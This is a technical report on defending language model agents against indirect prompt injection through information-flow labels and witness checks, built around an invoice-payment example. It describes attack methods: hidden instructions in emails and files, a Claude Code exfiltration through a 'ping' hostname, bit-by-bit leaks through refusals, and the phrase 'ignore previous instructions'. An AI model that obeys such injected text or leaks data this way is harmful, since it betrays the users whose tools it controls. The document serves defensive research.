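# Information-flow control and witness checks against prompt injection in language model agents

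## How injected text becomes an action, and where a defence can stand

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses, one step at a time, which software tools to run for a user. These tools may search a mailbox, open web pages, edit files, send messages or make payments. In an indirect prompt injection attack, an outsider puts instructions in content that the agent will read while working for a user, and the model acts on them as if they came from that user.

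Two kinds of defence work outside the model. Information-flow control labels data by its origin and permitted readers, carries the labels through every step, and checks them before a tool runs. Witness checks accept an action or a report only if evidence supports it from a source that neither the agent nor the attacker can write to. Either can replace or supplement classifiers, which score text for signs of attack, and cache eviction, which deletes text from the model's working state.

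### The loop and the single stream

An agent works in a loop. The user types a request. The model reads it and proposes a tool call, a short structured text with the name of a tool and its arguments. A separate program, the executor, runs the call and appends the output to the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation again, including the output, and proposes the next call. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer.

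*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's loop formally. At step t the agent holds a history hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) of observations and actions, and the model π draws its next action from that history, aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ). The executor runs the action and returns the next observation, oₜ₊₁. Because the model conditions on the entire history, which includes both the user's request and any stranger's email the agent has read, text in that email can influence the next action.

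Many tool calls only read data. The damage comes from privileged actions, which change something outside the agent or send data out. Yan and colleagues define the commitment point as the moment after the model proposes an action and before the executor runs it, when a bad proposal has not yet had any effect.

A stranger's email can steer a language model because the model processes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and tool output, such as the email, together as one sequence of tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that software splits text into. A developer can mark where the email begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes the model likely to respect them, but no mechanism guarantees that it will.

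Older computer systems also had to stop data from being treated as instructions, and they separate the two more firmly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, cites processors that refuse to execute memory reserved for data, and databases that accept prepared statements, where the programmer fixes the query before the user's input arrives. A model's context has no such partition. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. The long record of broken defences is strong evidence against the methods people have tried, but it doesn't prove that untried methods will fail.

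An agent also can't solve the problem by ignoring every instruction it finds in data. Tool descriptions and installable skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent) are written for the agent to follow. An invoice is an instruction to pay a certain sum into a certain account, and a user who asks an agent to pay it wants the agent to follow that instruction.

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces how the attacks developed. In the first attacks, the user was the attacker, typing "ignore previous instructions" at a chatbot. In 2023, researchers described indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim and the attacker never uses the application.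 One poisoned page can reach every user whose agent opens it. The analogy with SQL injection no longer fits well, because a SQL injection has a predictable effect and mostly stays inside the database, while an injected prompt may or may not work on a given run and, when it does, can affect anything the agent's tools can reach.

Brodt and colleagues describe how attackers hide instructions from the victim in text that matches the page background, in Unicode characters that the model processes but the screen doesn't show, and in images or audio. They also note that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker often also needs a jailbreak to get past the refusal. But if the injected instruction asks for something the model would ordinarily do, getting the text into the context may be enough. This matters for office agents because their ordinary work includes paying bills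 and forwarding files.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic released in 2025. The attacker hid a prompt in a code file. It directed the agent to read sensitive information, such as the API keys (access credentials for online services) in a project's settings file, and then to run `ping`, a harmless-looking command that tests whether a computer is reachable. `ping` first looks up the computer's name over the network. The attacker had the agent put the stolen data in that name, so the lookup delivered the data to a server he controlled. Claude Code asked the developer to approve many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it let `ping` run without approval.

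The paper examines eleven real-world attacks and classifies all of them as failures of secure information flow, the principle that sensitive data should not reach untrusted places. The researchers chose and classified the cases themselves, so the tally is an argument for the principle, not a measurement of any control. Saying afterwards that the keys should not have left is much easier than building a control that stops them and still lets the developer work.

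Injected text can come from a legitimate company as well as from a thief. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts designed to obtain local data and operating instructions as part of its anti-abuse measures, and says it will stop.

### Marta's invoice

The rest of this report uses one example for every mechanism. A user writes to an office agent, "Pay the invoice Marta sent yesterday." The agent can search and read mail, open files, send email and make payments. It searches the mailbox, opens Marta's email, and proposes a payment using the amount and account number it finds there, neither of which the user typed.

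In case A, the email also contains an instruction to forward a folder of contracts to an outside address. If the model follows it, the agent pays Marta and then sends the contracts to the attacker.

In case B, an injected line replaces the account number. The agent makes one payment with the right tool and for the right amount, but the money goes to the attacker.

The attacker could have got the text into the email by forging the sender, breaking into Marta's mail account, or writing a passage that Marta forwarded without reading. Incoming mail is an untrusted source, meaning a channel whose content an outsider can write, so the whole email is untrusted, including any legitimate parts.

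*ToolFence* (2026) defines injection as the model treating text supplied as task data as a reason to change "its subsequent tool calls or their arguments". This covers both cases, since case A adds calls and case B changes an argument. Case A also sends private data out of the company, but case B leaks none, so a defence that only protects private data would not stop case B.

Case B is the harder of the two because the user named no account. The true account number and the false one would both come from the same email, by the same route, and either would look consistent with the request. Yan and colleagues also use an invoice as their running example, but their user names the account in the request, and a line in the invoice redirects the money to a different one. Anyone who compares the proposed payment with that request can see the mismatch. In Case B, a human bookkeeper couldn't tell from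 the request which number was true either. A careful one would ring Marta on a number already on file, or look up which account the firm paid last time.

### Where each defence stands

A classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to be an attack. It can run on the email as it enters the conversation, or on the proposed call at the commitment point.

Cache eviction deletes the stored internal representations of text that the model has already processed, so that the model no longer attends to that text in later steps. A separate mechanism has to select which text to delete.

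Information-flow control labels an email when it arrives and tracks the label to the tool call, where a rule determines whether a value with that label may go into that argument. Microsoft's Agent Framework includes a version called FIDES, which gives every piece of content one label for how far to trust it and another for who may read it.

A witness check requires evidence from another source. For Marta's invoice, that could be a supplier record that contains her account number and can't be altered by incoming emails.

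Eviction and input classifiers are meant to keep the attacker's words from influencing the model. Information-flow control and witness checks are designed on the assumption that the words may already have influenced it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defends that assumption on general grounds, arguing that the model should be treated as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats any program it runs, and that rules should be enforced where the agent touches files, networks and other resources. On this view, even a model that is completely fooled by the injection and proposes to send off the contracts has caused no security violation if the call never runs.

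The defence then depends on someone writing a policy that captures what the user meant by "pay the invoice", and on every call passing through the enforcing software. The paper treats whether a policy matches the user's intention as an open research problem.

### What "witness" means

The word has no settled meaning in this literature, and some of its uses conflict.

In *PROVISO*'s prompts, the "witnesses" are four yes-or-no judgements that a language model makes about a proposed call: whether it stays within what the user asked for, whether its arguments have a proper source, whether policy permits it, and whether untrusted text brought it about. The model answers after reading the tool output, so an attacker's text can influence its answers. Yan and colleagues therefore treat the resulting summaries as external content, like the email. The summaries can help inform a decision, but they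 are not independent evidence.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating harm done by groups of agents, uses "witness" to mean an observer outside the agents that records their calls and messages. It also uses "witness set", a term from the theory of causation for the events one holds fixed while asking whether changing another event would have altered the outcome.

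*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a witness as a probe that takes the place of the program a tool call was meant to reach and reports what arrived without executing it. The paper studies faulty delivery with no attacker involved, but its results show that the call a model writes can differ from the action the computer performs. Among shell calls from real working sessions that carried code, escape sequences or long text, Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% in transit.

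The notes for fak, a software project that puts a permission check between a model and its tools, use "witness" in two further senses: a test or line of code that backs up a claim about the software, and the explicit clearance that quarantined text needs before it may re-enter the model's context. In fak's *Addressable KV Cache*, which deals with cache removal, the witness is a measured comparison between a model whose cache has lost the injected text and a model that never received it. The project reports that the outputs match exactly on a small synthetic model, which is evidence that the deletion worked but doesn't show whether anyone authorised a payment.

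The use of "witness" closest to the one adopted below comes from a separate project called DOS. fak's *the agent kernel · default-deny · Go* describes DOS as accepting a claim only when an independent witness supports it, such as the code's version history or a file read back from disk.

A survey of the field supplies a way to sort the useful senses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, call for a framework that separates what happened in an agent's run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it. A kind of witness check corresponds to each:

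- Authorisation evidence is proof that the user or a trusted record supports this call and its arguments. The supplier record with Marta's account number is an example.
- A replay check runs the agent's step again with some input removed or altered, to see what caused the call. If the forwarding of the contracts disappears once the email is gone, the email caused it.
- An execution record is a tamper-evident account of what the agent called and what happened, kept by an observer outside the agent.

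These are easy to confuse, but Wang and colleagues give a reason to keep them separate: a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. In the invoice example, removing Marta's email also removes the payment in the honest case, because the user asked the agent to act on that email. Using a replay to show that the payment depended on the email therefore doesn't yet show that anything is wrong. An execution record of case B, however well protected, will contain a correctly logged payment to the wrong account.

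### AgentDojo and the two measures

Researchers need common tasks and attacks to compare defences, and many use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent a task and simulated tools, such as a banking service or an office workspace. In the attacked runs, a tool output contains an injected instruction. A scorer separately checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

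Yan and colleagues describe one such case. A user and a friend had a dinner that cost 12.00 in total, and the friend sent the user 10.00. The agent has to work out the overpayment, which is 4.00, and return it. The subject line of a bank transaction contains an injected request to transfer money to another account and include the user's phone model in the transfer message. One agent, whose underlying model was specially trained against injection, noticed the suspicious subject line and stopped to ask permission for the refund. Another, whose prompt marked external text as something it should not take instructions from, stopped to ask the user for today's date. The attack failed in both cases, but the friend was not refunded.

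A defence needs to be measured on both security and usefulness. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks, with no attack present, that the agent completes while the defence is switched on. Some papers add utility under attack, the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task. An agent that refuses every call has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless because its benign utility is also close to zero.

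Yan and colleagues' comparison, over 2,516 attacked runs and 97 clean ones, shows that a defence can block nearly every attack and still leave many clean tasks unfinished. PIGuard, a classifier that screens each tool output, let 13 attacks succeed, about 0.5%, but the agent completed only 45 clean tasks. With SecAlign, the specially trained model, 87 attacks succeeded, about 3.5%, and the agent completed 86 clean tasks. Which is better depends on how much harm an attack would do and how much lost work the user will accept.

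In the same comparison, BIPIA, which does little more than put markers around external text and repeat the user's task, held the attacker to 5 successes in 2,516 (0.2%). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says persistent attackers have consistently evaded markers of this sort. Both findings can be true, because a benchmark run of this kind uses attack texts written beforehand, while a persistent attacker sees what failed and rewrites. Low attack rates therefore call for caution. The 0.2% was measured against those prewritten texts, and an attacker who has studied the markers may do far better.

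## Labels that follow untrusted data to the tool call

Before a tool call, information-flow control compares only labels, so rewording an attack doesn't help the attacker. An email from outside gets the same label whether it contains an invoice or an attack. The check therefore works against new attacks, but it can't tell Marta's genuine invoice from a forged one.

### Two labels and the rule for combining them

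Dorothy Denning set out the theory in 1976, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. It needs a set of labels, an order among them and a rule for combining them. In this order, x ⊑ y means that data labeled x may flow to a place labeled y, and higher labels carry more restrictions. Two labels combine into their join, written x ⊔ y, which is the lowest label at or above both. Anything computed from two inputs gets the join of their labels, so it carries every restriction that either input carried.

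*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the Microsoft paper that introduced FIDES, applies this to agents with one order for integrity and one for confidentiality.

The integrity labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. Untrusted is the higher label because a higher label means more restrictions. Trusted text may go anywhere, including into a document full of untrusted text, but untrusted text may not go where a policy requires trusted text. Since T ⊔ U = U, a summary of ten trusted emails and one untrusted email is untrusted.

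A confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. A smaller set stands higher, and the join is the intersection. Suppose Marta and the user may read Marta's email, while the user and the firm's lawyer may read the contracts. Only the user may then read a text that draws on both:

{user, Marta} ⊔ {user, lawyer} = {user, Marta} ∩ {user, lawyer} = {user}

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) gives an example that shows why labels must carry over from a computation's inputs to its output. A user asks an agent to merge an internal file of patient outcomes with a file of medical studies from an outside database, and to send the result to a doctor. The outside file contains an instruction to send the data to an attacker. A file operation merges the files without the model reading either one, so the instruction has no effect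 at that step. The model reads the instruction only when the agent opens the merged file, which the user's own system created. Software that labelled files by who created them would label the merged file trusted, but the join rule labels it untrusted because one of its inputs was untrusted.

### The basic planner, line by line

The planner is the part of the agent's software that determines, after each message, whether to query the model, run a tool or finish. Costa and colleagues start with a basic planner, and FIDES adds hidden variables, which keep untrusted text out of the conversation.

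The basic planner stores the conversation h and a single label L for all of it. In simplified notation, it does the following when a message m with label ℓ arrives:

```
1  h ← h + m
2  L ← L ⊔ ℓ
3  m is a user message or tool output:  query the model with h, label L
4  m is a proposed tool call:           submit the call, with label ℓ on

the tool name and every argument
5  m is a final answer:                 return it, label ℓ
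```

A surrounding loop carries out the planner's choice:

```
6  after a query:   give the model's reply the label L
7  before a call:   if policy(call) fails, abort
8  after a call:    give the output the join of the labels on the tool
                    name, the arguments and all data the tool may read
```

Line 2 makes the conversation's label grow, and no line ever lowers it, because text that the model read long ago can still influence its next call. In another case from Wu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a report, email it to Alice and then delete it. The report contains an instruction to delete every file in the folder if the agent plans a deletion. The agent reads and emails the report normally, and the attack takes effect at the third step.

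Line 6 gives the model's reply the label of the whole conversation, because nobody can reliably tell which messages led to that reply. Line 4 passes that label on to the tool name and every argument, even an argument that the user typed. If the user gives the landlord's account number and the model repeats it after reading an outside email, the repeated number is labeled untrusted.

Line 8 also applies to anything the tool may write. If the agent saves part of Marta's email in a notes file, the file becomes untrusted, and opening it in a later conversation makes that conversation untrusted too.

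The policy in line 7 can combine two rules:

- Under the integrity rule, a privileged action may run only if the join of the labels on the tool name and all the arguments is trusted.
- Under the confidentiality rule, a tool may send out a value only if everyone who will receive it belongs to the value's set of permitted readers.

The confidentiality rule alone limits where the data can go, but it doesn't stop an injected instruction from taking control of the agent. Under the integrity rule alone, the user can send private data to anyone, but a stranger's text can't cause the agent to send it.

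### The rules stop both attacks and the honest payment

Suppose the payment tool follows the integrity rule and the email tool follows both rules. The table shows the conversation's label at each step. The honest payment, case B and case A each start just after the agent opens Marta's email.

| Step | Integrity | Permitted readers | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types the request | trusted | anyone | nothing to check |
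| The agent finds and opens Marta's email | untrusted | user, Marta | lets it run, since it only reads |
| Honest invoice: the model proposes paying Marta's account | untrusted | user, Marta | blocks it under the integrity rule |
| Case B: the model proposes paying the attacker's account | untrusted | user, Marta | blocks it under the integrity rule |
| Case A: the agent opens the contracts | untrusted | user | lets it run, since it only reads |
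| Case A: the model proposes sending the contracts outside | untrusted | user | blocks it under both rules |

The two account numbers carry the same label, so the policy has to treat the honest payment and case B alike.

Costa and colleagues measured how the policy affects task completion on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o with no attack present. The policy cut the basic planner's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks, from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks and from 75.0% to 37.0% on office tasks. The rate for travel tasks hardly changed, because many of the tools they need may run on untrusted data as long as no private data leaves. In the attacked runs, successful injections fell from 152 to zero by the researchers' own count, which excludes cases where they thought AgentDojo's scorer had misjudged the outcome.

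The zero depends on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data. AgentDojo comes without labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's injections targets it. No attack could then arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. This is a fair test of the planner, but it doesn't show whether a company would label its own data correctly. If a company decided to trust the full text of emails from verified suppliers, for example, Marta's genuine invoice would go through, but so would case B whenever the attacker had broken into her account.

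### What the proofs cover

The classic guarantee in this field is non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated in 1982. For integrity, it means that an outsider can change the untrusted inputs in any way without changing anything trusted in the outcome. For confidentiality, it means that changing the secrets changes nothing that the public can see. Formally, write x ~ₙ y if x and y agree on all data whose label is n or lower. A program P is non-interfering if, for every label n,

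x ~ₙ y implies P(x) ~ₙ P(y).

Suppose n is "trusted" and x and y are two mailboxes that differ only in what outsiders wrote. Then all of the agent's trusted outputs must be the same for both.

Wu and colleagues adapt this into a property they call execution trace non-compromise, which holds when an attacker can't influence the sequence of steps an agent takes. Their system separates the planner from the executor. When a user asks for a summary of an outside document, the planner proposes opening it but never receives the text. Instead, it passes a reference to the text to a separate model instance, which writes the summary. If the planner tries to load the text itself, a security monitor blocks the attempt.

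This property alone would not prevent case B. A planner could propose paying "the account number in the output of step 1" for both the honest invoice and the forged one. The attacker could then send the money to the wrong account by changing the data, without changing the plan. Costa and colleagues also object that the practical version of Wu's system lets untrusted data influence plans indirectly.

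Both designs work even if the model follows the injection. Wu and colleagues assume that any untrusted input could make the model do anything, and the same reasoning applies to the basic planner. Even if the attacker dictated every word the model wrote after reading the email, line 6 would label those words untrusted and line 7 would block the payment. The model can write "this payment is trusted" in its reply, but the label is stored in a separate data structure that the reply can't alter. The guarantee therefore isn't weakened by a new jailbreak or a change of model.

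The guarantee depends on the software around the model and on the people who configure it, who have to label each source correctly. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental release of FIDES in which a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. An unlabeled web page reader would therefore add an attacker's text to the conversation as trusted. Microsoft says there is room for a stricter default and has asked developers for their views. Costa and colleagues also treat the user's messages as trusted, so an email that the user pastes into a request would normally get the wrong label.

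Every tool call must also pass through the check, with no other route to the network or the files. Each tool must read and write only what its developer has declared. This is hard to ensure because even a web search, which appears only to read, can show up in the website's visitor statistics, where an outsider may see it. Costa and colleagues exclude leaks through timing and the length of network packets from their model.

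### What a call or a refusal gives away

An explicit flow copies data into an argument, as when the agent puts a contract into an email. An implicit flow occurs when data influences whether something happens. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give the example of a program that sends an outsider the word "rich!" if a customer's bank balance is above a threshold. The message contains no secret, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above the threshold.

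Costa and colleagues prove that taint tracking satisfies explicit secrecy, a weaker property than non-interference. Let g be the combined effect on the stored data of the tool calls an agent made in some run. Explicit secrecy requires that if two data stores d₁ and d₂ agree on everything public, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too. This comparison holds the calls fixed, so it doesn't cover what an outsider learns from seeing which calls the agent makes. For example, an agent might read a confidential contract and decide from its contents whether to refresh a public web page. If the refresh tool takes no argument, the confidentiality rule has no value to check.

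Costa and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker property because, they argue, full non-interference would essentially forbid calling any tool with public effects after any tool that may read secrets. Their proof assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same input, which language models in ordinary use don't do.

Untrusted data can also prevent a tool call. If an injected line in Marta's email says that she has cancelled the invoice, the agent may finish without paying it. The policy can't prevent this because it checks only the calls that the model proposes.

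Tracking implicit flows through a program is tricky because a step that the program skips can reveal as much as a step it takes. Garby and colleagues use an example that goes back to the computer scientist J. S. Fenton in 1974. In outline:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold:  tmp = False
if tmp:  rich = False
if rich:  send_email("m@evil.com", "rich!")
```

Suppose the software raises a variable's label only when the program changes that variable. If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and secret. The program then skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `tmp` stays public, `rich` becomes false, and no email goes out. Either way `rich` ends up public, and its value reveals whether the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found this leak in CaMeL, a defence that tracks labels through programs that a model writes.

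Software can close the leak by stopping the run as soon as a secret condition is about to change something public, but an outsider who can see whether the run stopped then learns one bit about the secret. One bit rarely matters by itself, but CaMeL restarts failed attempts from an ordinary loop outside its label tracking, and Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker who adapts each attempt could extract a whole secret one bit at a time. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to find it.

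*Causality Laundering* concerns leaks in which an agent learns something from a refused call and carries it into a later call that the policy permits. The basic planner's formal loop aborts at the first violation. In the AgentDojo experiments, however, Costa and colleagues returned the refusal as a tool message so the model could try another way. This helps the agent finish its work but also gives the model the feedback that such a leak depends on.

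A model's refusals can also leak private data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) studies how outsiders get private data from a personal agent through ordinary requests, without prompt injection. In one attack, the outsider mixes true and invented records about a person on a shared page and asks the agent to clean it up. The records the agent refuses to delete are the true ones. In another, the outsider asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, which the model doesn't recognise as a request for information. In a third, the outsider makes the request in one channel and collects the answer in another.

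Shim and colleagues tried these attacks on an agent whose prompt required a strict procedure for checking identity and consent. The attacks leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items, whereas older attacks that the prompt was designed to stop leaked 1.9% to 3.0%. Shim and colleagues also built FlowSeal, which labels records by owner and, outside the model, checks every attempt to write or share data. Across their tests, FlowSeal kept leakage between 0% and 3.3%, and the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best other defence.

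These results strongly support moving the check out of the conversation, but they have little bearing on Marta's invoice, because Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model. FlowSeal also uses a language model to judge whether a proposed text discloses a protected record. That model is harder to manipulate because it doesn't see the conversation, but it can still be wrong.

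### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues set out to prove the full property, including implicit flows, for agents in general. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language whose basic operations include querying a model, copying or clearing a conversation, and running code that the model writes. Every value carries a label. The program's current position also has a label, which records the data that led the program there. Code that a model writes runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. If a secret leads the program to a step that would add a message to a public conversation, the run stops before the message is added.

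Their theorem has to allow for models that answer at random and for runs that stop early. Write ⟦x⟧ₘ for the probabilities of the possible outcomes of input x, as they appear to an observer who can see only data with label m or lower. These may add up to less than 1, since some runs never finish. Two such sets of probabilities, μ and ν, are compatible if a third set ω, with a total of at most 1, gives every outcome at least the probability that μ gives it and at least the probability that ν gives it. The theorem states that

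x ~ₘ y implies that ⟦x⟧ₘ and ⟦y⟧ₘ are compatible.

For example, suppose an agent pays the rent in 90% of runs with one email in the mailbox and in 70% with a different email, and otherwise stops without paying. The two sets of runs are compatible because the email affected only how often the agent finished. Now suppose that with the second email the agent instead pays a stranger in 70% of runs. Then ω would need at least 0.9 for the rent and 0.7 for the stranger. These add up to 1.6, which is more than 1, so the theorem rules out this behavior for trusted payments.

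Garby and colleagues also prove that the two sets of probabilities can differ by at most the average of the two chances of not finishing, which is 20% in the rent example. The guarantee is therefore weakest for agents that the rules stop often.

They checked their proofs by computer in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, and the theorems describe the same interpreter that runs the agents. This closes much of the gap between the formal model and the code in use, where mistakes are easy to make. In CaMeL, for instance, they found that inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text made the value count as trusted. Their own model still assumes that all data sources are inside the program, which isn't true of real mailboxes and banks.

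LLMbda also has an explicit command for endorsement, which means treating an untrusted value as trusted for one purpose. An agent might have a separate model sort an email into one of eight fixed categories and then endorse the category. The attacker can influence which category the model picks, which conveys at most three bits, but can't insert their own text. Another theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't be used to release secrets. The theorem doesn't cover integrity, so an agent that endorses the account number in Marta's email is again vulnerable to case B.

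Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda, let it write endorsements into its own plans, and ran it with three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the rules block this attack but also block legitimate tasks of the same kind. With Qwen3.7-plus, one of the three models, the agent completed 36 of 48 ordinary runs with endorsement and 30 without it.

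The labels account for only part of the low attack rate. Randori writes its plan before it reads any untrusted data, and in 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the plan would never contain the call that the attacker needed. The labels could affect the outcome only in the other 47 pairs.

### Asking the user

When a policy blocks a tool call, the software can ask the user to decide instead of ending the task. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs a call automatically when the labels satisfy the policy and asks for confirmation when they don't. The paper contrasts this with OpenAI's custom GPTs, which asked users to confirm every call. People who are constantly asked to confirm calls tend to approve them without reading the requests.

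Zhong and colleagues give an example of a justified exception to the integrity rule. A user asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list comes from an untrusted website, so buying from it breaks the rule, even though the user asked for the purchase. Zhong and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, RTBAS prevented every attack that violated the policy and reduced the share of tasks completed under attack by less than 2%.

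Microsoft offers the same option in its release of FIDES, where the approval request names the tool and the label that caused the block. This should work well in case A, because a user who asked the agent to pay a bill has good reason to refuse a request to send contracts to a stranger. In case B, the approval request looks the same as it would for the genuine invoice, so the user would still have to check the account number elsewhere.

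The number of questions also matters. Under the basic planner, every privileged action after the first outside email breaks the integrity rule, so an agent that reads mail all day would ask about nearly everything it does. Zhong and colleagues call this spread of restrictions label creep. RTBAS reduces it by estimating which parts of the conversation a call depends on.

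## Keeping the labels from blocking ordinary work

Over-tainting means marking a tool call as untrusted when no untrusted text affected it. Suppose the agent reads Marta's email, and later in the same conversation the user asks it to tell a colleague that lunch has moved to one o'clock. The email has nothing to do with lunch, but the conversation still carries the untrusted label, so the basic planner blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

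Developers have tried keeping untrusted text out of the main model's conversation, tracking more precisely which calls the text influenced, and letting someone declare a particular value trustworthy. All three let the agent finish more work, but some weaken the security guarantee.

### Planning without reading the email

Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, and the privileged model handles only the variables' names.

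CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns the pattern into a program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. For Marta's invoice, the plan might be:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Marta", date="yesterday")
details = ask_quarantined("Find the amount and account number", email)
pay(details.account, details.amount)
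```

An interpreter runs the plan. It fetches the email and tags it with its sources and permitted readers. It then gives the email to the quarantined model and tags the answer the same way. Before making the payment, it passes the payment call, the arguments and their tags to a policy, which allows or denies the call.

In case A, the quarantined model reads the instruction to forward the contracts but has no tool for forwarding them, and the plan contains no line that sends mail, so the attack fails before any policy applies. In case B, as in Wu and colleagues' system, the plan stays the same and the money goes to the attacker's account. Only the policy on `pay` can stop this, and the correct account number would carry the same tags as the attacker's.

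Isolation also limits what the agent can do. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. A request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list" is a problem because the agent must read the list before it can plan the steps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python, the language of the plans, lets variables change type, lets errors redirect the program and lets code inspect itself. These features make it hard to prove in advance where a plan will send its data.

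### Hidden variables and short answers

FIDES keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model picks each step after seeing the last result, and hides only the text that would raise the conversation's label. When a tool returns a result, the software does the following:

1. It compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation.
2. If the field's label is more restrictive, it stores the field in a new variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
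3. Otherwise it shows the model the field itself.
4. When the model later uses a variable's name in a tool call, it puts in the stored value, with the value's own label, just before the policy check.

The sender's address in Marta's email could stay visible if the mail server had authenticated it, and the body would go into a variable. The conversation would stay trusted, so the message about lunch would go through.

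A call can now carry several labels. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a policy requires a trusted context for deciding to send a message and for choosing the recipient, but allows the message itself to draw on a web search. If a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary on Slack, the quarantined model writes the summary into a variable and the main model sends it without reading it. A line injected into an email can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it can't change who receives it.

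The main model sometimes needs information before it can choose the next step. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. In FIDES, the main model can query the quarantined model for a yes or no. Constrained decoding, which rules out every token that would break a required format, limits the reply to those two answers. If the answer is yes, the main model has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool.

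A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes/no answer gives the attacker at most 1 bit and a choice among eight options at most 3. Together, k such choices carry at most k × log₂ n bits. An eight-digit account number takes log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 26.6 bits, so an attacker would need 27 yes/no answers or nine choices among eight options to pass one. This would work only if the main model, which hasn't read the attacker's text, happened to ask that many suitable questions.

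FIDES records the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would refuse an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection. That seems right, but restricting an answer to one bit doesn't limit the damage it can do. If the question is "Is this invoice due?", the answer determines whether the agent pays it.

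Short answers could still help with case B. If the firm has eight suppliers on file, the quarantined model could choose which of them sent the invoice, and the payment tool could take the account number from the file. The attacker might get the wrong supplier paid but couldn't add his own account to the file.

With GPT-4o and policy checks on, FIDES completed 59.0% of AgentDojo's office tasks, against 37.0% for the basic planner with the same checks. It also did better on banking (52.5% against 37.5%) and Slack (47.6% against 20.0%). It did worse on travel (41.0% against 73.0%), largely because GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. FIDES reached 68% on travel with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

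Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on. However, they say their policies don't check tool arguments, and such a policy would let case B through. They also left constrained decoding out of the planner they tested because they thought most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so the results don't show how well restricted answers work.

The policy is still needed when text is hidden. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the main model could still open a hidden variable and read the injection. None succeeded against a version that couldn't open variables, but it completed only 38.1% of Slack tasks, compared with 93.3% for an unprotected agent. The researchers classify over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks as requiring the agent to see data before it can choose its next step. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read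 a file and follow the instructions in it.

### Estimating what the email influenced

Other methods start from a conversation that already contains the email and try to determine whether it influenced the model's reply. Costa and colleagues describe one by Siddiqui and colleagues, called permissive propagation. It finds the messages that influenced the reply, has the model regenerate the reply from those messages alone, and gives the new reply the join of their labels. If the email isn't one of those messages, the reply stays trusted.

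This keeps the guarantee against explicit flows, because the model writes the final reply without the email. The choice of messages may still depend on the email, so it can leak some information. The search also adds many model calls. Zhong and colleagues, who built a competing system, put the number at 16 to 64 for a set of labels with four to six levels.

RTBAS screens the conversation in one pass. One version of the screener uses a second language model to identify which parts matter for the next call. The other uses a small neural network trained on attention scores, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to each part of the output. RTBAS then masks the parts that the screener marks as irrelevant, and only the remaining parts pass on their labels.

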